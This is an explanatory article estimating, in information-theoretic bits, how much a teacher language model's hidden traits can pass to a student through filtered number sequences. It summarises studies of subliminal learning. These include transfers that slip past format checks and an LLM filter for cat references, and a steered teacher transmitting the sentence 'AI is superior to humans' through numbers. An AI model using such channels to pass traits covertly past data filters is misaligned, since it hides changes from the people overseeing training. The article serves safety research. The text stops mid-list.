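# How much knowledge can teacher-generated numbers and code carry? Estimates in bits

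## What it means for sampled tokens to carry bits about a teacher

In subliminal learning, one language model (the student) acquires a trait of another (the teacher) by training on text that the teacher generated and that has no semantic connection with the trait. In the best-known case, the teacher prefers some animal and generates number sequences. After training on the numbers alone, the student names that animal as its favourite more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Cloud and colleagues, who reported it in 2025.

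Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice known as distillation, so it matters how much information can pass from the first model to the second. A favourite animal takes little information to specify, a new skill takes more, and a body of hazardous procedures takes more still. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, measures these amounts in bits.

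A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Nief and colleagues start with a base model, an ordinary chat model such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They turn it into a teacher with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation: "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They then ask the teacher for something unrelated, typically to continue a short list of three-digit numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything besides three-digit numbers and separators. They collect 10,000 valid rows, each a prompt with its completion. A fresh copy of the base model, without the cat prompt, trains on these rows and becomes the student. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives more probability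 to the token the teacher drew at each position. Finally, the researchers ask the student 50 questions about favourite animals, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain the word "cat".

Rows of this kind are the carrier data, and they need not be numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also obtained the effect with computer code and paraphrases of ordinary text. For numbers, they went beyond a format check by having a second language model read each sequence and flag any hint of cats, including the number 9 (for nine lives) and the codes 99, 97 and 116, which spell "cat" in ASCII. The preference still transferred, so whatever the rows carry is in the statistics of the numbers rather than in a meaning that a reader could recognize.

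### Coins, entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a fair die roll has log2(6), or about 2.58 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin has zero. An outcome of probability p has log2(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is the average surprise of its outcomes.

Suppose a box holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands tails 60% of the time. Somebody draws a coin at random (call the choice W), tosses it once and reads out the result X. For a listener who doesn't know which coin was drawn, heads and tails are equally likely, so the entropy H(X) is 1 bit. For a listener who knows the coin, the remaining entropy H(X|W) is 0.971 bits, which comes from the randomness of the toss. The difference, 0.029 bits, is the mutual information I(W;X), the amount that one toss reveals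 about the coin.

A hundred tosses have an entropy of about 98 bits, of which about 97 are chance. At most one bit can be about which coin was tossed, because the choice between two equally likely coins has an entropy of one bit. The tosses provide most of that bit, since a listener who guesses the coin from the majority result is right about 98 times in 100.

KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, compares two probability distributions directly. For outcomes that come from P,

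D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log2( P(x) / Q(x) )

is the average log-likelihood advantage of P over Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the 60% coin against a fair coin it comes to 0.029 bits per toss, the same number as before. This is no accident, since a fair coin is what one gets by averaging the two bent ones. (Training software usually reports such quantities in nats, which use the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

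### Raw entropy and signal

A three-digit number drawn uniformly from 000 to 999 holds log2(1000), or about 10 bits. A row of ten such numbers holds about 100 bits, and 10,000 rows hold about one million bits, or 125 kilobytes. These figures are upper bounds on the raw entropy, the total unpredictability in the tokens, because a model asked for random numbers does not draw them uniformly.

The million bits may include none about the teacher. If a physical noise source printed 10,000 rows, they would contain the full million bits and reveal nothing about any model. The quantity of interest is the signal, the information in the data that distinguishes one possible teacher from another. Let W be the teacher, drawn from a set of candidates, and let X be all the tokens in the data. The signal is I(W;X), as with the coins. The analyst chooses the set of candidates. With sixteen candidates, one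 for each of sixteen animals, the signal can never exceed 4 bits, however many rows the teacher generates. The limit is higher for a wider set in which teachers also differ in what they can do.

In subliminal learning, the cat prompt shifts the teacher's probabilities for digits as a side effect, and nobody chooses the digits to encode a message. A message that someone deliberately encodes in the tokens can contain almost as many bits as the tokens' raw entropy.

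### A ceiling on the signal

For incidental leakage there is an upper bound that requires no training run. Fix the prompts, and choose them without regard to W. Write P_w for the distribution of completions from teacher w, π(w) for the probability that w is the teacher, P̄ for the average of the P_w with weights π(w), and Q for the distribution of completions from the base model. Mutual information is the average divergence of the individual teachers from their common average:

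I(W;X) = Σ π(w) · D(P_w‖P̄)

Now bring in the base model. For any completion, log(P_w/P̄) equals log(P_w/Q) minus log(P̄/Q). Averaging both sides over teachers and their completions gives

I(W;X) = Σ π(w) · D(P_w‖Q) − D(P̄‖Q)

The last term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger:

I(W;X) ≤ Σ π(w) · D(P_w‖Q)

What remains is to go from whole texts to tokens. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. D(P_w‖Q) is therefore the sum, over all positions, of the expected divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the base model's, given the tokens that the teacher has already produced. With n tokens in all, and an average of d bits per token,

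I(W;X) ≤ n · d

The signal is at most the number of tokens times d, the average KL divergence per token from the base model. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) proves this kind of bound for any reference distribution. The base model is a natural choice because every teacher is a small modification of it, and because d is then easy to measure by running both models over the teacher's samples and averaging the difference in log-probability per token.

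The proof holds even though the tokens depend on one another, but it requires the prompts to be independent of W. If the cat and owl teachers received different prompts, the prompts themselves would reveal the teacher, and the student sees them during training. Nief and colleagues draw their prompts from a pool of roughly 640,000 possible number prompts that has nothing to do with animals.

When the data has been filtered, the safe value of n is the number of tokens before filtering. A filter that works only from the rows cannot create signal, but it can concentrate it, since someone who keeps 10,000 rows out of a million may happen to keep the most informative ones. A filter designed around the trait, like the judge Blank and colleagues used to find references to cats, depends on W, so its pattern of rejections could add a trace of signal. When the filter removes few rows, both effects should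 be small.

The bound can also be far too loose. The term that drops out of the proof, D(P̄‖Q), measures what all the candidate teachers have in common. If every teacher's prompt has the form "You love X", and that wording changes the digits in the same way for every animal, the change adds to d but reveals nothing about which animal X is. The bound n · d also grows without limit as n increases, while the information about W cannot exceed the entropy of W. For the two coins, the bound after a hundred tosses is 2.9 bits, although the true value cannot exceed 1 bit.

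### A worked example with an assumed divergence

We assume, without having measured it, that d is 0.001 bits per token. The true value will vary with the teacher and the carrier. A d of 0.001 bits is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51.9% of the time. We also assume that each number takes four tokens (three digits and a separator), so a row of ten numbers takes 40.

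| | One row of ten numbers | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 400,000 |
| Raw entropy, at most | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Signal, at most, if d = 0.001 | 0.04 bits | 400 bits |

On these figures, the signal is at most 0.04% of the raw entropy. A single row provides almost no evidence, because 0.04 bits shifts the odds between the teacher and the base model by only about 3%. The signal matters when it accumulates over thousands of rows. The ceiling is proportional to the divergence d, so if the true divergence were ten times smaller, 10,000 rows would hold at most 40 bits.

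The same average divergence can be spread evenly across tokens or concentrated in a few. A divergence of 0.001 bits at every token gives the same total as one bit at one token in a thousand. A token carries one bit, for example, when the teacher is certain of a digit to which the base model gives a probability of one half. In practice, the divergence seems to be concentrated. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the transfer to "divergence tokens", the few places in the data where a teacher with another trait would have favoured a different token. Masking those positions in training removed most of the effect.

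Whether 400 bits is a lot depends on the task, and Fano's inequality gives a way to judge. To reliably pick the right teacher from M equally likely ones, any method needs about log2(M) bits of signal, which is about 4 bits for sixteen teachers and about 20 for a million. A method that has fewer bits must make mistakes, and the inequality sets a minimum error rate. With 10 bits and a million candidates, for example, it will name the wrong teacher at least 45% of the time. Scarlett and Cevher explain the logic in terms of the doubt that remains after a guess. Whether the guess is right is a yes-or-no question worth at most one bit, and one has to search the other candidates only if the guess is wrong.

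For sixteen animals and an error rate of 5%, the exact form of the inequality requires 3.5 bits. At the assumed 0.001 bits per token, no method could collect that from fewer than 88 rows. Nief and colleagues use 10,000 rows, more than a hundred times as many. The true divergence in their data may be lower than 0.001 bits per token, and the students may well make poor use of the signal.

### What a student extracts

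A trained student depends on its starting weights, the rows, and the random choices of the training run, such as the order of the rows. Of these, only the rows depend on which teacher was used. By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from the rows can hold more information about the teacher than the rows do. Ten passes over the same data may get more of that information into the weights than one pass, but they cannot increase the amount available.

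Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach this ceiling. In ordinary sampled-token training, the student sees only the one token the teacher drew at each position, which is a noisy substitute for the teacher's probabilities. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this noise. They made a teacher by adding a known steering vector (a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour) to the base model's internal activations, then measured how closely a student could recover the vector. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences, while one trained on sampled tokens was still well short after tens of thousands.

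Part of that contrast comes from the data. A complete list of probabilities contains much more about the teacher than a single draw from it, and the n · d ceiling applies only to sampled tokens, so it doesn't limit training on probabilities. In the same experiments, recovery from a fixed set of sampled sequences improved for a while with further gradient steps and then got worse. Chen and colleagues explain that some components of the vector barely affect the numbers, so the student learns them late, and those late steps also amplify the chance errors in the sampled tokens. Because the data were fixed, the change was in how much of their signal the student extracted.

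The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can matter as much. Blank and colleagues trained students with plain stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, which scales the step separately for each parameter. Both reached similarly low loss, but the students reliably acquired the preference only with Adam. Blank and colleagues report that Nief and colleagues did get transfer from plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but say they could not replicate that result. Evidently, a student can fit the numbers about as well without taking on the trait.

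A student may also learn a trait without always showing it. Nief and colleagues found that students trained with one system prompt mostly lost the preference when the question came with a different prompt or none. The weights were identical in each case, so they held something that the students' answers didn't show. A test of favourite animals can therefore understate what the student learned. By contrast, n · d can overstate how much information the data held.

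### The base model as a codebook

All these counts depend on what the student already has. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside the meaning of messages and treated a message as "one selected from a set of possible messages". If the sender and receiver both have that set, bits measure only the selection, however large the selected message is.

If two cooks own the same book of 1,024 recipes, one can tell the other what to make for dinner in 10 bits by sending the recipe's number, even if the recipe is three pages long. A cook without the book would need all three pages. More generally, if the receiver's prior gives an item probability p, it takes about log2(1/p) bits to identify it, and an item the receiver would never have come up with takes as many bits as writing it out in full.

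A shared base model works like the shared book. Blank and colleagues ran the number experiment with teachers whose prompts told them to love haiku or to behave like a pirate. After training on the number sequences, the student answered a question about rivers with a three-line poem in the first case, and introduced itself as a captain in search of treasure in the second. Qwen could already write in both styles, so the numbers only had to make one of its existing styles more likely than the others, which takes few bits to specify.

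Decoding the trait also requires the right model, because a pattern in the digits points to "cat" only through the quirks of a particular model's weights. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass through unrelated data as long as teacher and student share a base model. Blank and colleagues tested the link between digits and traits directly by extracting steering vectors for ten animal and emotion traits from Qwen and from OLMo, a model of different origin. They then measured how much each vector helped its own model predict numbers from a teacher with the same trait. The vectors reliably helped when the numbers came from the same model, but OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. Qwen's numbers still carried the signal, and an analyst with a copy of Qwen could still have computed the likelihoods and identified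 the trait.

Some preferences seem impossible to teach through numbers. Blank and colleagues tried sixteen animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the corresponding vector to Qwen's activations never made the animal the model's favourite, and none of the four passed to a student through numbers. Qwen can write about rabbits, but it appears to lack a single direction that turns on a liking for them, so a small push from the data has nothing to act on. A correlation across sixteen animals is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the numbers select among behaviours the student can already switch into.

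How much the same 400 bits can convey therefore depends on what the student already has. If the student and teacher share a book, 400 bits are more than enough to address any entry in it, since 2^400 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A student that lacks the content altogether would need it spelled out, and 400 bits hold only fifty characters of plain text at eight bits each, or a few times that with good compression.

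## One animal preference in thousands of rows of numbers

A single animal preference is the smallest of the messages to compare. Picking one of sixteen equally likely animals takes 4 bits. We can also measure the preference by how much the student's answers change. If the base model names the owl in 1% of its answers about favourite animals and the student names it in 60% after training, the log-probability of "owl" has risen by log2(60), or about 5.9 bits.

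The 5.9 bits measure only the increase for the answer that became more likely. The combined probability of the other answers fell from 99% to 40%, so each became about 1.3 bits less likely if they all shrank in proportion. Averaged over the student's new answers, the shift is 3.0 bits, the KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones. Real students can show similar increases for a single answer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on numbers from dog-loving teachers. The probability of "dog" averaged 73% in these students and 1.1% in control students, a difference of about 6 bits.

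The figures of 4 and 5.9 bits measure the information needed to identify the student's favourite animal, not the change in its weights. Most of the students described here train with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds small low-rank matrices to them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at rank 8, a common setting, these matrices contain about 20 million adjustable numbers, or 320 million bits at 16 bits each. Two training runs that use the same rows in a different order end with different values in these matrices but may still end with the same favourite animal.

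Both figures also depend on the base model already representing the animal. Experimenters usually make sure that it does. Tang and colleagues ranked 46 animals by the probability that the unmodified base models gave each one, and picked their targets from near the top. In the smallest models, the chosen animals started with probabilities of 0.11% to 1.24%, so by the log2(1/p) rule, identifying one of them to such a model takes 6.3 to 9.8 bits.

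The bit count stops being a useful estimate when the base model has no existing disposition that matches the message. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that a prompted teacher could not pass on the statement "AI is superior to humans" through its numbers. Picking that statement from a list of sixteen slogans would also take 4 bits, so the message's length doesn't explain the failure. The base model knows every word of the statement but may have no single disposition that numbers can strengthen. Familiarity with a concept isn't enough either, since simple one-concept preferences passed clearly in only one of the four models tested.

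However, some transfer can occur even when the student's codebook is not identical to the teacher's. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between Pythia models that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. The student beat every control in 19% of these runs, compared with 97% when teacher and student shared a base model. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35 points with a shared base model.

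### From 1,000 rows to 40,000

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured how much of a teacher's preference reaches a student as the number of rows grows. They used sixteen animals and sixteen plants, chosen beforehand from the answers of unmodified models. For each target, a Qwen teacher with a prompt such as "You love tigers" continued number sequences. A second teacher, without the preference, generated rows under the same format rules and word filter. They trained one student on each teacher's rows, with identical settings. They then asked both students 60 questions, such as which animal they would choose for a poster, and scored each of the sixteen candidates as a one-word answer.

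The matched control is the student trained on the neutral teacher's numbers. Training on any numbers can shift a model's favourites, so Dong and colleagues subtracted the control's score for each candidate from the other student's score. They then checked whether the target had gained more than each of the other fifteen candidates. By chance, the target would rank first about once in sixteen times.

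| Targets | Rows | Targets that beat every rival | Bits received, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,000 | 2 of 16 | 0.04 |
| Animals | 40,000 | 14 of 16 | 3.0 |
| Plants | 10,000 | 2 of 16 | 0.04 |
| Plants | 100,000 | 11 of 16 | 1.9 |

The last column is an estimate from Fano's inequality, applied in reverse. If we guess that the teacher's favourite is the candidate with the largest gain, and a fraction e of our guesses are wrong, then the guesses hold at least 4 − h(e) − e · log2(15) bits about the teacher, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability e. With 14 right answers out of 16, this is 3.0 of the 4 bits. With only 16 targets, the figures are rough, and 2 right answers out of 16 is hardly distinguishable from chance.

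A few rows would probably be enough to identify which of the sixteen teachers generated the data, even though conveying those 4 bits took tens of thousands of rows. Dong and colleagues generated their rows greedily, so the teacher always produced its most probable token, and the prompt and the teacher together determine each row. An analyst with a copy of Qwen could run all sixteen teachers on the same prompts and rule out every teacher whose numbers differ from those in the data. The divergence of 0.001 bits per token in the earlier worked example doesn't apply to these rows, which are far more informative.

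The number of rows therefore reflects how poorly the student extracts the signal, not how much signal there is. Chen and colleagues traced slow learning to the randomness of sampled tokens, but greedy rows have no such randomness. Greedy tokens don't show how close the second most likely token came, so the student still gets less information than the teacher's full probabilities would give it. New rows helped more than extra passes over old ones, since the preference grew with the number of distinct rows even when the total, counting repeats, stayed at 60,000.

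Each row of numbers also carries little of the preference compared with a worked solution to a school mathematics problem. On Dong and colleagues' log-probability scale, 1,000 worked solutions gave animal targets an advantage of 2.6 over their rivals, while it took 10,000 rows of numbers to give an advantage of 2.9. A worked solution has many more tokens than a row of numbers and can vary in more ways. But going from 1,000 to 4,000 solutions added almost nothing.

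Specifying one animal preference and one plant preference takes 8 bits. Dong and colleagues put both into the teacher's prompt and found that they competed. The student picked up the first-mentioned preference about as strongly as it would have alone, but picked up the second only weakly until the dataset grew large. Mixing rows from prompts in both orders made the two transfer more evenly. The rows could carry 8 bits in either case, so the competition must come from how the two preferences affect the teacher's digits or from how the student learns from those digits.

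### Tigers that become lions

When trained on only a few rows of the tiger data, the student often came to prefer lions instead. Dong and colleagues saw the same kind of substitution with other targets: whale replaced dolphin, owl replaced raven and eagle, and fern, rose or pine replaced several other plants. With more rows, the student usually came to prefer the intended target over the substitute.

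A student that picks the lion when its teacher loves the tiger is wrong, but its answer can still carry information about the teacher's preference. The list of sixteen animals has three big cats: lion, tiger and cheetah. If students came to prefer the lion whenever the teacher loved one of the three, and at no other time, that answer would narrow sixteen candidates to three. It would provide log2(16/3), or 2.4, of the 4 bits needed to identify the animal. The remaining 1.6 bits would distinguish among the three cats. The estimate of 0.04 bits for 1,000 rows doesn't count such near misses, so the true amount is probably higher.

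When a small dataset fails to teach a student the right preference, the learned LoRA update can be pointing in the wrong direction rather than being too weak. Dong and colleagues tested this on plant preferences by multiplying the update by larger and larger factors. For several students trained on little data, no factor made the target plant the top choice. Training on a larger dataset changed the update's direction.

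Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, used longer lists and also found that a teacher's preference can transfer to related items. They gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, 30 cities or 30 animals, usually trained students on 10,000 rows, and measured how much the student's preference for every item on the list increased. When the teacher preferred emerald, for example, the student's preference for "green" rose more than its preference for "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases some rival gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 508 of them a rival from the same group, such as the same family of hues, did. These rates look much worse than 2 misses in 16, but the lists are longer, their items are more alike, and the datasets are smaller than Dong and colleagues' largest.

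Once the topic is known, it takes one more bit to specify whether the teacher loves or hates it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes students that trained only on numbers and afterwards represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about the same whether the teacher loved owls, thought about them, or hated them. But the students' written answers depended on the teacher's attitude. Students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of crimson-hating teachers. For owls the rates were 9% and 0%. Even the students of hating teachers gave the trait a higher log-probability than the base model did, so they had picked up the topic as well as some of the attitude.

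### Redrawing the numbers from a histogram

If a few bits are enough, they could sit somewhere as simple as the frequency of each number. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia-160M, a small language model with no chat training. The experiment ran as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each of which ended in the target animal. This produced the teacher.
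2. The teacher continued prompts that contained 10 to 20 random three-digit numbers, and a format check left 10,000 usable completions.
3. From each completion they took the first number, and counted how often every number occurred.
4. They took completions from the untouched base model, kept the prompts, the punctuation and the number of entries, and replaced every number with an independent draw from the teacher's histogram.
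5. One fresh student trained on the redrawn rows, another on the teacher's real rows, and a control on the base model's own rows.

In the redrawn rows, no number depends on the prompt or on its neighbours, and only the frequencies come from the teacher. Students trained on these rows still gave "dog" an average probability of 46%, compared with 73% for students trained on the real rows and 1.1% for the controls, so the redrawn rows kept 62% of the transfer. Across four animals and three variants of Pythia-160M, they kept between 40% and 92%. When Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a preference for elephants in four versions of OLMo-1B, a larger model from another family, the redrawn rows kept only 5% to 36%.

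A histogram can hold far less information than the rows it summarizes. With one bin for each number from 0 to 999, there are about 2^4,800 ways to distribute 10,000 counts among the 1,000 bins, so the histogram can hold at most about 4,800 bits, or 600 bytes. The 10,000 numbers in sequence could hold up to 100,000 bits, nearly all of it in their order.

Much of the 4,800 bits is also chance. An average bin has ten counts with a random error of about three, so we can distinguish only a few levels of the teacher's true frequency from each count. If the teacher's frequencies could take any value, each bin would give perhaps two bits of information about them, or about 2,000 bits for the whole histogram.

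The amount is far smaller for a teacher close to its base model. The divergence assumed in the worked example, 0.001 bits for each of the four tokens per number, would leave at most 40 bits in a histogram of 10,000 numbers. The Pythia teachers probably diverge more, because their fine-tuning visibly changed how they continue a list. A 4-bit choice fits easily within any of these estimates. Drawing some 100,000 new numbers from the histogram, about ten for each row, adds no signal, because they all come from the same 10,000 original numbers.

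Transfer depends on which numbers are frequent, not only on how uneven the histogram is. Tang and colleagues kept the shape of the histogram but reassigned its frequencies at random among numbers of the same length, which leaves the raw entropy unchanged. In five of six comparisons, transfer fell to near the level of the controls. Raw entropy is also a poor guide to transfer across models. Among eleven Pythia-160M models, those whose teachers produced less varied numbers tended to show stronger transfer.

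The range of 40% to 92% probably overstates how much of the transfer the histogram accounts for. The fine-tuned teachers had learned to stop early, and in Pythia-160M their real rows contained only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers on average, while the redrawn rows contained about ten. When Tang and colleagues cut the redrawn rows to one number each, the transfer of the dog preference fell from 62% to 29% of the transfer from the real rows.

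Each row has only about one number, so the teacher's numbers have hardly any order to destroy. The missing part probably lies in how the number depends on its prompt. Two teachers could have identical histograms and still be easy to tell apart, for example if one answers prompts full of high numbers with low numbers and the other answers them with high numbers. Separately, Tang and colleagues deleted the example numbers from the students' prompts but kept the teachers' completions unchanged. The average gain over the controls after ten passes fell from 28 percentage points to 13. The deleted numbers were random and held no information about the teacher, but the students evidently needed them to make full use of the completions.

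The low figures for OLMo suggest that more of its signal depends on context. Its strongest teachers also produced mostly one number per row, so row length doesn't obviously explain the difference, and longer training on the redrawn rows didn't close the gap in the two cases Tang and colleagues tried. But the OLMo experiments used a different animal and different training settings, so we can't tell from them whether the model family is the cause. The result also varies between copies of one Pythia model saved at different stages of pretraining. Ten-number redrawn rows gave about as much transfer as real ones after 115,000 and 125,000 steps, but only 62% as much at the end. When Tang and colleagues trained students from different stages on the same teachers' data, the proportion depended mainly on the teacher.

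Earlier shuffling experiments suggest that the signal depends on context. Tang and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues, working with GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues, working with Qwen and Gemma, shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its responses. Transfer dropped sharply, even though shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears. Frequencies can transmit a preference in some small base models, but they seem to carry only a minor part of the signal in the instruction-tuned models that most of the animal experiments use.

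### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

According to one account, the signal lies in particular numbers that are linked to the animal inside the model. A language model scores possible next tokens by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each token. If the vectors for "owl" and some number overlap, raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of the other, an effect called token entanglement. A teacher that prefers owls would produce the linked numbers slightly more often, and a student that learns to produce them would also become more likely to answer "owl".

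Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested the idea without training any students. He told Llama models to love a certain number, then measured how probable each of 18 animals became as the favourite. The overlap of the stored vectors predicted the result only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Llama has single tokens for three-digit numbers, but Qwen splits them into digits, so it has no single vector for a number such as 087. When Velmurugan scored whole numbers digit by digit in two small Qwen models, he found no positive association. His experiments concern prompts, and a link that didn't appear in them could still matter in training.

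The more direct objection is that transfer still occurs without entangled tokens. Velmurugan cites Schrodi and colleagues' finding that entanglement is not necessary when a student trains on a teacher's data. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) makes the weaker claim that entanglement contributes to the transfer of a number preference through number sequences but is not the main route.

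Zhao and Zhong used mutual information to measure the signal in entangled numbers. For each trait, they found the ten numbers that most strengthened it when a prompt told the model to love them. They then calculated how much information those numbers, as the first number in a completion, carry about whether a teacher has a given trait. This quantity did not predict which traits gained in students trained on sampled numbers, as it should have if entangled numbers held most of the signal. The correlations were between −0.13 and +0.06 across colours, cities, animals and trees. Comparing how two traits shift the probabilities of all the numbers predicted the gains better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.63. The useful signal therefore appears to be spread over many numbers, with a small shift in the probability of each.

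Divergence tokens are the positions where a teacher with another trait would have chosen differently. The same digit can be a divergence token in one row and uninformative in the next, which fits the evidence that context matters. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training on these positions alone preserved the transfer in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments. It also compares the log-likelihood of each token in an owl-loving teacher's output under owl-loving and neutral prompts. Within a row, the five tokens with the largest absolute differences account for 67% of the total absolute difference.

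Dong and colleagues found a weaker role for the tokens at which the teacher departs from the base model. They left the first such token in each row out of the training loss, which removed just under 6% of all tokens. The target's advantage fell from 2.0 to 1.1 at 10,000 rows, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 at 60,000 rows, where most of the transfer survived.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dong and colleagues masked only the first departure in each row. They kept later departures in the loss and left the masked token in the text as context. Once a teacher has produced a different digit, the rest of the row continues from that digit and may differ as well. The student can learn from those later differences even though it is never trained to predict the first one, so masking a token lowers the weight of the evidence at that position without removing the information from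 the row.

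## Recovering a known steering vector from numbers

A student's answers about its favourite animal show that some information reached it, but they measure the amount only crudely. An experimenter can measure it more precisely with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers (3,584 in the two models most relevant here). The experimenter chooses the teacher's list before the teacher generates any data, then compares it with the student's list after training.

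### A trait prompt as a single vector

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct holds a list of 3,584 numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each of its 28 layers reads and adds to. Blank and colleagues recorded the residual stream on number prompts, once with a trait prompt such as "You love cats" and once with a neutral prompt. The teacher's vector is the average difference between the two recordings. They obtained the student's vector by comparing the trained student with the base model, using the neutral prompt for both.

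The measure of similarity was the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. During training, the student's vector turned steadily towards the teacher's. For students whose teacher had no trait prompt, the cosine stayed at about 0.1. That is larger than chance would usually produce, since two random vectors with 3,584 entries usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Training on any model's numbers may therefore produce a little of the same shift.

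Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher's vector from the prompted teacher while it generated numbers, and its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the students acquired the preference. They also reset a trained student's activations along the learned direction to the base model's values, which removed more than half of the preference.

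Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which have no intended meaning, and the students still moved in the teacher's direction, with cosines above 0.5. The numbers therefore carried information about which random vector the teacher used. A questionnaire about preferences would not have detected this, because the students showed no recognizable trait.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute that prompted teachers work this way. They trained students of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on 30,000 rows from either a steered or a prompted teacher. Students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, and the match peaked at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although their animal preferences shifted about as much or more.

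Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured how the trait prompt changed the model on number prompts. A student could match one vector and not the other. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, without assuming what it should look like, and it did not reliably reproduce the preference. *Subliminal Steering* also reports that preliminary attempts to recover a vector from a prompted teacher's numbers failed.

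A prompt changes the activations at every layer and what the model attends to, so a single vector can only approximate its effect. The accuracy of the approximation seems to vary with the model. A steered teacher differs from the base model only by the vector, so it is a better case for measuring information than a prompted teacher.

### The divergence per token, measured

The earlier worked example assumed a KL divergence of 0.001 bits per token. A measurement by Blank and colleagues gives an actual value for one teacher. They took the numbers that the cat-loving Qwen had generated and computed a model's average loss per token (the negative log-probability it assigns) under three conditions. The last column assumes 10,000 rows of 40 tokens, as before.

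| Model that scores the numbers | Loss, in nats per token | Advantage over the base model, in bits per token | Over 400,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.727 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model with the teacher's vector | 0.682 | 0.065 | 26,000 bits |
| Base model with the cat prompt | 0.586 | 0.203 | 81,000 bits |

The teacher is the base model with the cat prompt, so its advantage on its own samples estimates d, the KL divergence per token, if it sampled at its ordinary temperature of 1 and the filter removed few rows. The estimate is 0.2 bits, two hundred times the value in the worked example. The vector alone recovers about a third of this advantage, so even in Qwen it leaves out most of the prompt's effect on the numbers, at least at the strength and position that Blank and colleagues tested.

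At 0.2 bits per token, a row of 40 tokens provides about 8 bits of evidence. The cat-prompted teacher is then typically about 280 times more likely than the base model to have written the row. Ten thousand rows raise the ceiling on the signal from 400 bits to about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

The teacher's loss on its own samples also estimates their raw entropy, at 0.586 nats or 0.85 bits per token. If a number takes four tokens, it holds about 3.4 bits, compared with 10 for a uniform draw. This lowers the estimate for the full dataset from a million bits to about 340,000.

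Much of the 81,000 bits probably has nothing to do with cats, because the n · d bound also counts the effect that all prompts of the form "You love X" have on the numbers. Blank and colleagues expected the vectors for different traits to overlap for the same reason, so they subtracted the average over five traits from each vector. After that, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was typically nearly perpendicular to the other teachers', so the numbers contain some trait-specific information. Scoring the cat teacher's numbers under an owl prompt would show how many bits of it there are.

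### A teacher with a known vector

*Subliminal Steering* introduced the experiment that removes these ambiguities. Morgulis and Hewitt first trained a vector that makes a model produce a chosen animal or sentence, and added it to almost every layer of the teacher. The steered teacher then generated rows of 10 to 40 three-digit numbers. Finally, they froze a fresh copy of the base model and trained only a new vector inside it to predict 10,000 of these rows.

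The recovered vector had a high cosine similarity with the original in all four models tested, while vectors trained on an unsteered teacher's numbers had a cosine similarity near zero. The match was weaker for sentences than for single animals. Still, with the vector recovered for "AI is superior to humans" added, Qwen answered neutral questions by repeating that sentence, which a prompted teacher had failed to pass on. Like the recipe number, the vector only has to point to something Qwen can already produce.

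Chen and colleagues simplified this experiment to find out why subliminal learning needs so many rows. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which both have residual streams with 3,584 dimensions.

1. For each of five animals (cat, dog, eagle, lion and raven), they trained a teacher's vector on 50 questions and answers. They capped its length at 0.5 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so that it would disturb the model only slightly.
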